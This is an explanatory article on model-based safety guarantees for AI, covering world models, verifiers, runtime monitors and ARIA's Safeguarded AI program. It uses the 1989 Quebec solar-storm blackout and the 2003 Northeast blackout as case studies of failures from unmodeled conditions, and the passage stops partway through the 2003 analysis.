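# Infrastructure failures from unmodeled conditions as tests of model-based safety guarantees

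## What a model-based safety guarantee promises, and how power grids are modeled

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for giving an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee before anyone relies on it, much as engineers certify an aircraft or a nuclear plant. The guarantee is either a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. It is model-relative, meaning that it applies only if a particular mathematical description of the world is right. Operators of power grids and telecom networks have used mathematical models to plan and run their systems for decades, and some of their largest failures began with a condition that the models left out or got wrong. What can we learn about model-relative guarantees from failures of infrastructure that engineers had modeled well?

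### World model, specification, verifier

The name "guaranteed safe AI" comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper defines such a system by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the environment behaves and how the system's actions affect it. A safety specification states formally which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

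Without a world model, a verifier can prove facts only about a system's inputs and outputs, such as that a grid controller never orders a power plant above its rated output. To prove that the controller never blacks out a city, the verifier needs equations for the plants, the lines, the demand and whatever else might disturb them. Dalrymple and colleagues do not require anyone to understand the controller's inner workings, as long as the verifier can use the world model to prove the result.

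Under their definition, the model should include all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification. Where feasible, the modelers should also overapproximate conservatively, which means building the model to allow more behaviors than they expect, so that the real one is among them. One technique is nondeterminism, in which the modelers specify a set of things people might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier has to confirm that the specification holds for every member of the set. A modeler who cannot forecast a city's demand on a January evening might allow any value from 3 to 9 gigawatts. The proof then holds for any demand in that range, but not for a demand of 10 gigawatts. A controller that must cope with a wider range has to keep more capacity in reserve.

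Nobody expects the model to be complete. Dalrymple and colleagues let the level of detail depend on the specification and on where the system will operate, so people must judge which effects are relevant, and the proof does not check that judgment. An unmodeled condition is a state, cause or interaction that affects the outcome but is missing from the model, either because people misjudged its relevance or because they never thought of it.

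What is a proof worth, then, if the model might be wrong? Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple first answer in a footnote. Suppose that the specification covers *n* steps, and that a verifier has proved a policy (the rule by which the AI chooses its actions) safe over those steps relative to the world model. Suppose also that there is good reason to think the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least

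(1 − ε)^n.

The policy stays safe as long as the model holds at every step. The chance that the model holds is at least 1 − ε at the first step, and at least 1 − ε at each later step if it has held at all the earlier ones. Multiplying these chances over all the steps gives the formula. The result is a lower bound on the chance that the policy stays safe. The actual chance may be higher, because a wrong model does not always lead to harm.

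Suppose a controller adjusts the output of power plants every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 90 percent over one year and about 35 percent over ten years, even if the proof is flawless. The proof doesn't provide a value for ε, which has to come from evidence about the world. How small ε must be for a grid depends on how often people will tolerate a blackout.

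To guard against errors in the model, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether observations still fit the model's assumptions. If they stop fitting, the operators can disable the AI system. Where an abrupt stop would be dangerous, as in a moving car, a simpler backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. For self-driving cars, they propose a backup with a more restricted specification and a world model that rests on weaker assumptions. Like a moving car, a power grid cannot safely be stopped while operators work out what has gone wrong. The arrangement works only if the monitor detects the mismatch in time and the backup's model does not have the same gap.

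### Why grids and phone networks

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI take much of their inspiration from older branches of engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues write that about a quarter of the bridges Americans and others built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. Model-based safety has its track record in infrastructure, and that record includes failures as well as successes.

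The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, started a program called Safeguarded AI in 2024. Its founding thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), described an AI "gatekeeper" that would let an autonomous system act only within agreed specifications. The program aimed to show, in at least one narrow domain, that AI tools could improve on existing operations in both performance and robustness. Suggested early demonstrations included balancing electricity grids and allocating antenna beams and radio subchannels in 5G mobile networks.

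Grids looked attractive because they fit Dalrymple's criteria for choosing a domain. Dalrymple wanted phenomena that are known in principle, with a solid scientific consensus and adequate measurements, and predictable in principle, meaning that small differences in the starting conditions do not make the forecast unreliable. Ideally the difficulty would be that "there's just a lot of moving parts." Engineers have understood the physics of alternating current since the nineteenth century, and grids are full of sensors. Grid failures are therefore unusually informative, because missing science is less likely to explain an error in a grid model than an error in a model of an epidemic or an economy.

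AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* puts the annual cost of balancing supply and demand in Britain at over £3 billion. Operators lack a detailed sense of how close they are to a blackout, so they keep extra fossil-fuel plants ready even when renewable energy is available. One project with ARIA funding, the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, aims to give operators enough confidence to let AI coordinate devices at the edge of the grid. Its researchers blame the industry's reluctance so far on the lack of safety guarantees. If a guarantee persuades operators to keep fewer plants in reserve, the grid will depend on the model for some of the protection that spare capacity provides today.

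The program has since changed direction. In November 2025, Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading AI models had improved faster than the program's design assumed, so many of the capabilities ARIA had meant to fund would probably arrive anyway. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the program and moved its £18 million to a broader open-source toolkit for mathematical modeling and proof. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control depend on. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for AI in cyber-physical systems (physical equipment controlled by software), though ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* confirms that the first-round projects will run to completion.

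Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as program director, set out the new plan in May 2026. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* focuses first on cybersecurity and plans to reach other domains, including energy and telecommunications, as the tools mature. Its possible applications still include power dispatch, grid modeling and transmission planning. For physical systems, Ammann envisions either planning tools whose recommendations carry guarantees relative to a formal model, or automated systems that combine a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller. Neither kind of system is close to running a national grid. In the autumn of 2026, ARIA was inviting proposals for verified security software, at £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The program is due to end in late 2027.

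### How a grid stays up

The *Reliability Primer* (2024), written by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), describes an alternating-current grid as working like one very large machine. North America has four such grids, called interconnections. In each one, the conventional generators turn in step, and customers consume electricity the instant plants produce it.

Frequency, the number of cycles per second of the alternating current, shows whether supply matches demand. It is normally 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. It falls when customers draw more power than the plants produce, because the generators slow down, and rises when the plants produce too much. Heavy spinning turbines resist sudden changes of speed. This resistance, called inertia, gives automatic governors a brief moment to feed more steam to the turbines that are still running. If a large generator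 in Kentucky fails, the frequency dips from Miami to Toronto and generators across the whole eastern interconnection make up the loss. Solar farms, batteries and many wind turbines connect instead through inverters, electronic devices that convert direct current to alternating current. FERC staff warn that, because of how their controls work, a single fault on the network can disconnect many of them at once.

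Voltage has to be controlled more locally. Besides the power that does useful work, an alternating-current system needs reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain the electric and magnetic fields in lines, motors and transformers. When reactive power runs short, voltage sags, and below a certain point it collapses uncontrollably. A surplus on a lightly loaded system can raise the voltage until current arcs across the insulation. Generators and capacitor banks supply reactive power, and devices called reactors absorb it. This equipment has to be fairly close to where it is needed, because reactive power travels poorly over long distances.

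A protection relay automatically disconnects equipment when its readings cross a set threshold. Engineers set up relays to disconnect as little of the system as possible, which usually protects the grid as well as the equipment. But electricity flows over every available path, and operators cannot direct it the way a valve directs water. When one line is disconnected, its load shifts to the others at once. If that overloads a second line, a relay disconnects it too, and the failures can continue in a cascade. In November 1965, a relay with an incorrect setting disconnected a heavily loaded 230-kilovolt line near the Ontario border. Other lines followed, and 30 million people in Canada and the United States lost power, some of them for thirteen hours.

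The main defense is the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single major element. Suppose two parallel lines each carry 400 megawatts into a city, and either can safely carry 700. If one fails, the other has to take all 800 and fails too, so the operator must keep the combined flow to 700 or less even while both lines are working. After a real loss, operators generally have at most 30 minutes to get the system back to where it could survive another.

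Guarding against one loss at a time makes sense if simultaneous losses are very rare. Suppose two lines each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, both lines will fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same multiplication for redundant safety components in AI systems, also on the condition that failures are independent. A common-cause failure, in which one shared cause disables many components, makes the calculation invalid. In July 1977, lightning knocked out two 345-kilovolt lines that shared a tower north of New York City. The plants inside the city could not meet its demand alone, and the blackout that followed affected nine million people. Operators in most areas now prepare for certain double or triple losses, especially where lines share a structure.

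The last resort is load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Relays do this automatically when the frequency falls far enough, and operators can also order it. On July 2, 1996, a line in Idaho sagged into a tree, a relay wrongly disconnected a parallel line, and a blackout spread through the western interconnection. Nearly the same conditions returned the next day, but when the voltage around Boise began to collapse, an operator disconnected customers there to save the wider system. FERC staff write that even with all these defenses, neither the Commission nor anyone else can guarantee that blackouts will not occur.

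### Planning models and real-time models

Grid engineers rely on two kinds of model, and a failure can begin in either.

A planning model represents a future grid, which may be tomorrow's or the one a utility hopes to have in ten years. Planners assume a level of demand, a set of working plants and a range of weather, then simulate how the system would respond to a list of possible failures. The results determine what companies build and how much reserve they hold. Part of this work concerns resource adequacy, which FERC's *Grid Reliability and the Role of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* defines as the ability to supply enough electricity for consumers' needs. It covers fuel and transmission as well as generating plants. The results apply only to the scenarios planners choose, so if a storm is colder than any they simulated, the results don't show how the grid would respond.

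A real-time model represents the grid as it is now. Sensors report voltages, flows and switch positions, but some readings are noisy and others never arrive, so a computer calculates the most likely current state of the whole network, a process called state estimation. Every few minutes, software simulates the loss of one element after another from that state and alerts operators if any single loss would cause trouble. Errors usually come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than from the equations. A line may be out of service while the model still has it in operation, or a disturbance may start in a neighboring network that the model represents only crudely. The two kinds of model are also linked, because operators often work within limits that planners calculated months before. A mistake in the planning study can therefore affect daily operation without showing on any screen.

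In the vocabulary of guaranteed-safe AI, the network equations and their data are the world model, and the N-1 criterion is the specification. The software that simulates each loss serves roughly as the verifier, though simulating a list of cases is much weaker than proving a statement about all the behaviors that a model allows.

### Reading a blackout as a test

No grid that has suffered a major blackout was running under a formal proof of safety. No theorem has failed, therefore, and the blackouts are evidence by analogy. They show what capable engineers with strong incentives left out of their models, in a field with good physics and long experience, and whether that should count against model-based guarantees for AI is a point on which critics and defenders disagree. To get anything useful out of a particular case, one has to establish four things about it:

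1. What the model predicted. If it showed the danger and people carried on regardless, the model is not to blame.
2. What actually happened, in order.
3. Whether anyone already knew of the missing condition.
4. Whether the fault lay in the model, its inputs, the specification or compliance.

Whether the effect was already known determines how conservative overapproximation could have covered it. If an engineer had measured the effect or an earlier inquiry had described it, the modelers could have widened their set of allowed behaviors to include it. If nobody had thought of it, they could have covered it only by luck or by leaving a margin large enough to absorb unexpected effects from any source.

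Locating the fault is harder, and the categories overlap. The model is at fault when its equations or assumptions exclude something that matters. The inputs are at fault when sound equations receive bad data, as would have happened in 1965 to any model that contained the intended setting of that Ontario relay instead of the actual one. The two lines on one tower in 1977 illustrate a weak specification, since a grid can satisfy a rule about single losses and still black out when lightning takes out a pair. Compliance fails when people don't do what the rules and the model assume they will. On August 10, 1996, heavily loaded lines in the western United States sagged into untrimmed trees, and 7.5 million people were affected. A proof about that grid would presumably have assumed the proper clearance between the lines and the trees.

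## The 1989 Hydro-Québec collapse and currents induced by a solar storm

On March 13, 1989, a solar storm blacked out Quebec, leaving more than six million people without power for nine hours. The storm distorted the current on the grid of Hydro-Québec, the provincial utility, and protection relays disconnected the devices that were holding up the voltage, even though those devices could have withstood the distortion. Ten years earlier, engineers on the other side of Canada had seen a storm trip a relay in much the same way.

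### How a solar storm gets into a power line

A geomagnetic storm begins when a coronal mass ejection, a cloud of charged particles thrown out by the Sun, strikes the Earth's magnetic field. The collision drives currents of millions of amperes through the upper atmosphere. As these currents fluctuate, they change the magnetic field at the ground, which induces an electric field.

The electric field drives current through anything that conducts. Most of Hydro-Québec's grid stands on the Canadian Shield, whose igneous rock conducts poorly, so the transmission lines were an easier path for the current. This geomagnetically induced current enters a line through the ground connection of a transformer at one end and leaves through another transformer at the far end. It changes direction so slowly, compared with the grid's 60 cycles per second, that it is nearly direct current.

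The induced voltage equals the field strength multiplied by the distance the line covers in the direction of the field. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces standards for the grid, works through an example in its *2012 Special Reliability Assessment Interim Report* (2012). An eastward field of 10 volts per kilometer acts on a 160-kilometer line whose ends lie 155 kilometers apart from west to east, inducing about 1,550 volts in each of the line's three phases. Each phase has a resistance of 4.665 ohms, so the three in parallel have 1.555 ohms. With no other resistance in the circuit, the current would be about 1,550 ÷ 1.555, or roughly 1,000 amps. The full circuit also includes transformers, ground connections and a neighboring line, and solving it gives 762 amps, or 254 per phase.

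Power lines can carry that much extra current, but it causes problems in transformers. Transformers pass power between their windings through a magnetized iron core. Alternating current magnetizes the core in one direction and then the other, and designers make the core large enough to avoid saturation, the point at which the iron can hardly be magnetized any further. Direct current adds a constant magnetizing force in one direction. For half of each cycle, both currents magnetize the core in the same direction, the core saturates, and the transformer draws a large spike of current.

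Kirkham, Makarov and colleagues (2011), in *Geomagnetic Storms and Long-Term Impacts on Power Systems*, put the normal magnetizing current of even a large transformer at 10 amps or less. They also describe a 1979 storm that sent up to 10 amps per phase through a line in British Columbia. In modeling of that storm, the transformers' magnetizing current rose from 0.32 amps to 35, with peaks as high as 150.

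The spikes increase the transformer's demand for reactive power, which the grid needs to support its voltage. They also contain harmonics, which are currents at multiples of the grid's normal frequency. A storm therefore lowers the voltage over a wide area and distorts the signals that relays measure.

### Ninety seconds in March 1989

Hydro-Québec's main grid carried power about 1,000 kilometers from northern dams to Montreal and Quebec City. Five 735-kilovolt lines ran from the La Grande complex near James Bay, and five more ran from Churchill Falls and Manicouagan in the east. The La Grande side relied on seven static VAR compensators, which quickly supply or absorb reactive power, to control the voltage. The sequence below comes from NERC, and the last three times are calculated from the intervals in its account.

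| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:44:17 and 2:44:19 | Overload relays trip two compensators at Chibougamau |
| 2:44:33 to 2:44:46 | Four more shut down at Albanel and Némiscau |
| 2:45:16 | An overvoltage relay trips the last compensator, at La Vérendrye |
| About 2:45:25 | All five lines from La Grande trip within one second |
| About 2:45:31 | Churchill Falls separates from the grid |
| About 2:45:49 | The whole grid has collapsed |

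The loss of the La Grande lines removed 9,500 of the grid's 21,500 megawatts of generation. Automatic load shedding could not disconnect enough customers to compensate, and when Churchill Falls separated, a second load-shedding scheme had no load left to disconnect. The blackout did not spread to the neighboring grids because Quebec's grid is not synchronized with them. High voltages after the separation, not the induced current itself, damaged two transformers at La Grande and some other equipment.

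Each of the seven compensators had a protective element sensitive to harmonics. At Chibougamau, for example, the overload protection responded to the peak of the current wave, so a distorted wave with tall peaks could trip it even if the 60-hertz part of the current was within limits. Hydro-Québec later found that the compensators could handle the effects of the storm. Kirkham and colleagues report that none of them would have tripped with the settings the utility then adopted.

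The unmodeled condition was therefore harmonic distortion from the storm at all four substations within the same minute, strong enough to trip relays whose settings did not allow for it. The loss of all seven compensators was a common-cause failure, roughly as likely as a single strong storm. The storm also disabled the compensators just when saturated transformers were drawing extra reactive power.

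Kirkham and colleagues point out that a cascade can result from arguably correct protective actions. Each relay protected its compensator, and an engineer checking the relays one at a time might have found nothing wrong. The fault lay partly in a model that left out how relays respond to harmonics, and partly in a specification that did not require the grid to survive the loss of all seven compensators.

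### What engineers already knew

Solar storms had disrupted telegraph lines in 1859 and 1921. According to Eos, another series of storms disturbed electrical and communication grids in August 1972. In 1973, engineers published work on transformer heating from induced currents. Stauning's *High Voltage Power Transmission Line Disturbances Occurring During Large Geomagnetic Storms* lists further disturbances to transmission lines in July 1982 and February 1986.

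The closest precedent was the 1979 storm in British Columbia. Harmonics from the storm twice caused a relay meant to detect unbalanced currents to trip a 500-kilovolt line, and the utility BC Hydro added a filter to remove the second harmonic from the relay's input. The paper describing the episode did not appear until 1989. Hydro-Québec could not have predicted from this episode that it would lose seven compensators in a minute. Even without a precise forecast, the modelers could have used a conservative overapproximation, which assumed that a strong storm might trip any relay sensitive to harmonics.

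Other utilities had similar failures even after the Quebec blackout. New Zealand's grid company, Transpower, considered its risk low because its lines were fairly short, the country lay at middle latitudes, and many of its transformers had resistors in their ground connections. In November 2001, a storm tripped the compensator serving Christchurch, and a transformer in Dunedin failed within a minute of the storm's onset. Béland and Small's *Space Weather Effects on Power Transmission Systems* recounts that the compensator's relay had tripped before, always with the second harmonic present. In 2003, a relay in southern Sweden that was too sensitive to the third harmonic disconnected a 130-kilovolt line and caused a blackout of 20 to 50 minutes.

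### New settings and storm rules

Hydro-Québec raised the tripping limits on its compensators. During a storm alert it also blocks them from tripping, so the protection only sounds an alarm. The utility now accepts some risk to the compensators to keep them supporting the grid, which reverses the priority of 1989.

By 1996 the utility had also installed capacitors in series with several of its 735-kilovolt lines. A capacitor blocks direct current, so it stops the induced current. Hydro-Québec had planned most of this work before the blackout to make the grid more stable, and protection against solar storms was largely a side benefit.

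The utility also improved its monitoring system, which proponents of guaranteed-safe AI would call a runtime monitor. Units at eight substations measure the positive and negative peaks of the voltage 60 times a second. An asymmetry between the two indicates even harmonics, a sign of saturated transformers. At the time Béland and Small wrote, operators responded to an asymmetry of 2.2 percent or a sufficiently severe storm warning by cutting the maximum flow on major lines by 10 percent, bringing as many lines as possible into service and suspending tests. The measurements give no advance notice, so the utility also subscribes to storm forecasts. In 1989, only 59 seconds passed between the first compensator trip and the last, too little time for operators to rearrange a grid.

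Béland and Small concluded that the main network could now operate correctly "during any realistic geomagnetic storm." Hydro-Québec later said that solar activity had not disrupted its grid in the 24 years after the blackout. That record is encouraging, but a storm worse than the 1989 one could still exceed what Béland and Small considered realistic.

### A storm for planners to test against

In 2013, FERC ordered NERC to write standards for geomagnetic storms. One of them, TPL-007, requires planners to simulate a benchmark storm on their own grids and to prepare a remedy if the grid fails the test. NERC's *Benchmark Geomagnetic Disturbance Event Description* (2016) sets the peak electric field at 8 volts per kilometer for a place at 60 degrees geomagnetic latitude, which engineers measure relative to the magnetic poles, with ground like Quebec's. For other places, planners scale it:

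E = 8 × α × β volts per kilometer.

The factor α accounts for latitude, because storms weaken away from the magnetic poles. NERC approximates it as 0.001 × e^(0.115L), where *L* is the geomagnetic latitude in degrees, and limits it to between 0.1 and 1. The factor β accounts for the ground's conductivity and is higher where the ground conducts less well. It is 1 for the reference ground in Quebec, and NERC's regional values run from 0.21 to 1.17. At 55 degrees, α is 0.56, so the benchmark is about 4.5 volts per kilometer on ground like Quebec's and 5.2 where β is 1.17.

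NERC describes the benchmark as roughly a once-in-a-century storm but had only 21 years of suitable data. Its analysts took magnetic readings from northern Europe for 1993 to 2013, calculated the electric fields that the same fluctuations would have induced in Quebec's ground, and averaged them over areas about 500 kilometers wide. They extended the resulting curve by eye to estimate a hundred-year field of 3 to 8 volts per kilometer.

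NERC then fitted statistical models of extreme values. Its preferred model used every day on which the field exceeded 1 volt per kilometer and allowed for the Sun's 11-year cycle. It estimated a hundred-year field of 3.72 volts per kilometer, with a 95 percent confidence interval reaching 5.77. A benchmark of 8 is nearly 40 percent above that upper limit. Another model also allowed for the solar cycle but used only the largest value from each year, and its interval reached 12.33. NERC reasonably preferred the first model because it made better use of the data, but the apparent margin depends heavily on the method.

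The record also begins four years after the Quebec blackout, so the estimate of the peak field does not include the 1989 storm. NERC did use the 1989 readings from Ottawa to model how the benchmark storm varies over time. A separate analysis that NERC cites gives a return period of 70 to 600 years for the 1859 storm, the largest on record. NERC judged that storm probably rarer than once a century, so passing the benchmark test does not show that a grid would survive a repeat of it.

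Suppose someone proves a grid controller safe for any field up to the benchmark. If a stronger storm comes once a century on average, the assumption that none will come adds about 0.01 a year to the model error rate, ε, before any other assumption is counted. The 0.01 is extrapolated from 21 years of readings. At that rate, the assumption has about a 90 percent chance of holding for ten years.

Averaging over 500 kilometers hides local peaks, where the field can be two or three times as strong as it is nearby. NERC initially excluded these peaks after simulations showed that a stronger field in one 100-kilometer square had little effect on currents across the rest of a network. It later added a supplemental storm to account for them. NERC's *Supplemental GMD Event Description* (2017) describes the peaks as lasting two to five minutes and extending about 100 kilometers from north to south.

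### The storm of May 2024

The largest geomagnetic storm in over two decades reached the Earth on May 10, 2024. US forecasters telephoned grid operators six hours ahead, and the operators arranged extra generation and postponed some maintenance. *Monitoring Space Weather Effects on the North American Grid* (Olson, 2026) reports that the grid stayed stable and served all its customers throughout the three-day storm, even though induced currents reached the highest levels in a NERC database that goes back to 2013. *Implementing Geomagnetically Induced Currents Mitigation During the May 2024 "Gannon" G5 Storm* (Mac Manus, Rodger and colleagues, 2025) reports that Transpower, in New Zealand, carried out a mitigation plan it had developed with researchers.

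Some equipment still disconnected in May 2024. NERC's *May 2024 Geomagnetic Disturbance Event Review Plan* (2024) lists harmonic filters that tripped on a 345-kilovolt line in western Canada, and harmonics may also have helped to trip a smaller line and a capacitor bank. These failures were the same kind as in 1989, but small enough for the grid to absorb. Olson reports that measured currents matched utilities' models well, but notes that more areas need analysis. The result is good evidence for the models of current flow, but weaker evidence about a once-in-a-century storm, because storms of this size are more common.

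Planners were still using the benchmark in the spring of 2026. According to ERCOT's *2026 Geomagnetic Disturbance Vulnerability Assessment GMDVA Update* (2026), the Texas grid operator was studying reference fields of 8 volts per kilometer for the benchmark storm and 12 for the supplemental one. The Secure the Grid Coalition, a campaign group, objects that such thresholds are far too low, and its *Speed to Power RFI Response Letter* (2025) calls them "a small fraction of what has already occurred in the real world." Part of the dispute may come from comparing different quantities, since one station can record a local peak well above a 500-kilometer average without proving the average wrong, but the short record behind the benchmark is harder to dismiss.

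The Quebec blackout depended on how relays responded to harmonics, so a stronger benchmark would not by itself have prevented it. In February 2025, ERCOT asked equipment owners to list anything their protection systems might disconnect because of harmonics during the two study storms. If an owner doesn't know that a relay is sensitive to harmonics, the equipment it protects will be missing from the list and will keep running in the simulation, however strong the simulated storm is.

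## The 2003 Northeast blackout and monitoring tools that had silently failed

On August 14, 2003, a blackout that began near Cleveland, Ohio, cut power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Operators in Ohio had an hour between the first critical line failure and the start of the cascade, compared with the minute or so that Hydro-Québec's operators had to react in 1989. They spent most of that hour unaware that anything was wrong, because software that should have warned them had stopped working.

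FirstEnergy, a utility, ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. MISO, the Midwest's reliability coordinator, monitored the grids of FirstEnergy and other utilities. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives the fullest account of what happened at both. NERC published its own technical report in July 2004.

### How software works out the state of a grid

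State estimation starts from the fact that a few quantities determine all the others. These are the voltage and the phase angle at each bus, a junction where lines, plants or customers connect. The phase angle describes the timing of the alternating voltage at one bus relative to another. If a line's resistance is negligible, the power it carries from bus 1 to bus 2 is

P = (V₁V₂ / X) sin(θ₁ − θ₂),

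where V is voltage, θ is phase angle and X is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. Let x be the full list of voltages and angles, and z the list of sensor readings. Then

z = h(x) + e.

The function h contains a formula like the one above for each reading, and e is the measurement error. There are usually more readings than unknowns, and no x fits them all exactly. The software therefore searches for the x that minimizes a weighted sum of squares,

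J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²,

where σᵢ is the typical error of sensor i, so that accurate sensors count for more. Because h is nonlinear, the software begins with a guess and repeatedly adds a correction,

Δx = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹ HᵀR⁻¹ (z − h(x)).

Here H contains the derivatives of h at the current guess, and R is a diagonal matrix of the σᵢ². The process ends when the corrections become negligible. Sometimes they don't shrink enough, and the estimator fails to find a solution.

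The differences between the readings and the fitted values, called residuals, help identify bad sensors. If h is right and the errors are random, J should be close to m − n, the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. If J is much larger, the software discards the reading whose residual is largest relative to its expected size and solves again.

This test works only if h is right, and h depends on a record of which lines are in service. Suppose two identical lines together carry 800 megawatts into a city, and each carries 100 megawatts per degree of difference in phase angle. One line fails, but the record still lists it as in service. The sensors correctly report 800 megawatts on the first line, 0 on the second and 800 in total. If all three have a typical error of 10 megawatts, the best fit is an angle of 4 degrees, with 400 megawatts on each line. J is then 40² + 40² = 3,200,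 when it should be about 2.

The software detects an error but looks for it in the three readings, which are all accurate. Discarding any one reading still leaves a misfit of at least 320 megawatts. Correcting the record makes all three fit, with an angle of 8 degrees.

If the city had only the sensor for the total, the outcome would be worse. An estimator can always fit one unknown exactly to one reading, so it would report 400 megawatts on a line carrying 800, with a residual of zero.

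### MISO's estimator stops solving

MISO's estimator normally ran every five minutes and supplied the starting point for contingency analysis, which simulated single losses. At about 12:15, it produced a solution with an unacceptably large mismatch. A 230-kilovolt line belonging to the utility Cinergy was out of service, but MISO had not yet set up the automatic link to send the line's status to the estimator. An analyst corrected the record by hand and had good results from both programs by 13:07. The analyst had switched off the five-minute trigger to investigate the problem, and went to lunch without switching it back on.

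MISO's staff noticed the problem at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again because its model still showed the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio as in service. A tree had caused that line to fail at 14:02. The line was outside MISO's area, and its status was also not linked automatically to the estimator. At 15:09 an operator mistakenly told the engineer working on the problem that the line was in service, and the engineer spent the next 20 minutes trying to fit the readings to the wrong network. A call to PJM, the neighboring coordinator, established that the line was out. The contingency analysis ran successfully at 15:41. According to the Task Force, both programs were back in automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade, but NERC says that the automatic contingency analysis did not work properly again until after the blackout.

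The loss of Stuart–Atlanta had no significant effect on the flows around Cleveland and mattered only because one wrong entry in the record disabled the model of the whole region. The estimator's failure was visible, but MISO's tool for monitoring key groups of lines continued to produce results that treated a failed line as working. Its data on line outages came from a database that some companies updated only once a day. NERC found that, with current data, the tool would have shown by 15:10 that one more failure would overload a line near Cleveland.

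### Ninety minutes without an alarm

FirstEnergy's control room received its last valid alarm at 14:14. The alarm program had stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up until they overflowed its buffers. GE, which supplied the software, later traced the stall to a race condition, a flaw whose effects depend on the timing of two processes. The two processes had written to the same data at the same moment, and the corrupted data sent the program into an endless loop. Formal verification is well suited to catching such bugs because a verifier can check every possible order of events in a model of the program, whereas testing covers only the orders that occur during the tests.

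At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm program failed. A backup server automatically took over its work, including the stalled program, and failed 13 minutes later. Both failures triggered automatic pages to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. The diagnostics showed every process running, so the staff believed the problem was solved, but the alarm program was still frozen. The staff did not check with the operators, who did not know there had been a problem.

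Most of the control system still worked. It collected accurate data on FirstEnergy's lines and sent it to neighboring control rooms, and FirstEnergy's operators could have looked up the status of any line. They had no reason to, because an absence of alarms normally meant that nothing had changed. When the neighboring utility AEP called at 14:32 and again at 15:19 about a line that had briefly disconnected, the operators replied that they had no alarm for it and saw no problem.

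The absence of alarms should itself have raised suspicion. According to NERC, scores of routine alarms would normally have arrived in the more than 90 minutes before the operators began to suspect a failure. If 40 alarms normally arrived in 90 minutes, independently of one another, the chance of a ten-minute silence would be e^(−40 × 10/90), or about 1 percent. Real alarms come in clusters, which makes silences more common, but a simple program that counted alarms could still have flagged this one well before the first important line failed at 15:05. FirstEnergy had no such program, although its alarm software had failed before.

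At 15:42 an operator finally told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating and that "we've got something seriously sick."

### From three trees to eight states

By then, contact with trees had tripped three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines. This table gives each line's load as a percentage of its emergency rating, the most it may carry for a limited time.

| Time | Line | Loading | Cause |
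|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% | Tree contact |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% | Tree contact |
| 15:41:35 | Star–South Canton | 93% | Tree contact |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star | About 120% | Relay read overload as a fault |

Each loss moved power onto the remaining lines. When Hanna–Juniper failed, more than 1,200 megavolt-amperes (a measure that combines useful and reactive power) shifted to other lines, and the estimated loading on Star–South Canton jumped from 82 to 120 percent of its normal rating, still within its emergency rating. But Star–South Canton had already touched a tree at 14:27, while carrying less than 55 percent of its emergency rating. It had burned back the branches and reconnected automatically, and it did so again at 15:38 before failing for good three minutes later.

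Power then shifted onto the lower-voltage 138-kilovolt network. The extra load heated these lines, which expanded and sagged into trees and the smaller lines below, and twelve of them had failed by 15:59. Another, the Dale–West Canton line, carried 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating for more than 20 minutes before failing at 16:05:55. The Sammis–Star line, the last 345-kilovolt path into northern Ohio from the southeast, failed two seconds later.

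No tree had touched Sammis–Star. Its relay calculated the apparent impedance, which is voltage divided by current:

Z = V / I.

A short circuit draws a large current and pulls the voltage down, so a low value of Z, the ratio of voltage to current, normally indicates a fault. A heavy overload can also lower Z. If the voltage falls by 10 percent while the current doubles, Z drops to 45 percent of its previous value. The third of the relay's three protection zones reached well past the end of the line, as a backup in case other relays failed to clear a distant fault, so it responded to higher values of Z than the other two. The overload brought Z within the third zone's range, and the relay disconnected a line that had no fault.

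Over the next five minutes, relays set in this way disconnected another thirteen important lines in Ohio and Michigan. Power surged around Lake Erie through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario to reach Detroit and Cleveland, and more relays responded to the surge as if it were a fault. The Northeast separated from the rest of the eastern grid with too little generation to meet its demand, then split into smaller islands. Most of New England stabilized and kept its power. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 plants had shut down. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and the Task Force cites estimates that the blackout cost the country $4 billion to $10 billion.

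### Four faults with different remedies

The fault in MISO's estimator was in its inputs, which included a stale record of the lines in service. Its equations were sound, and it solved as soon as somebody entered the right status for the Stuart–Atlanta line. Line ratings could also go stale. FirstEnergy gave Sammis–Star an emergency rating of 1,310 megavolt-amperes, while MISO, PJM and AEP all used 1,076. A flow at FirstEnergy's limit would have been 22 percent over the limit in the other three models.

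FirstEnergy's control room lacked a separate check on its alarm program. An alarm program is a basic runtime monitor that notifies people when a reading leaves its expected range. Its designers can let silence mean that all is well only if something else confirms that the program is running. A backup server gave little protection against this common-cause failure, because it inherited the stalled program from the first server.

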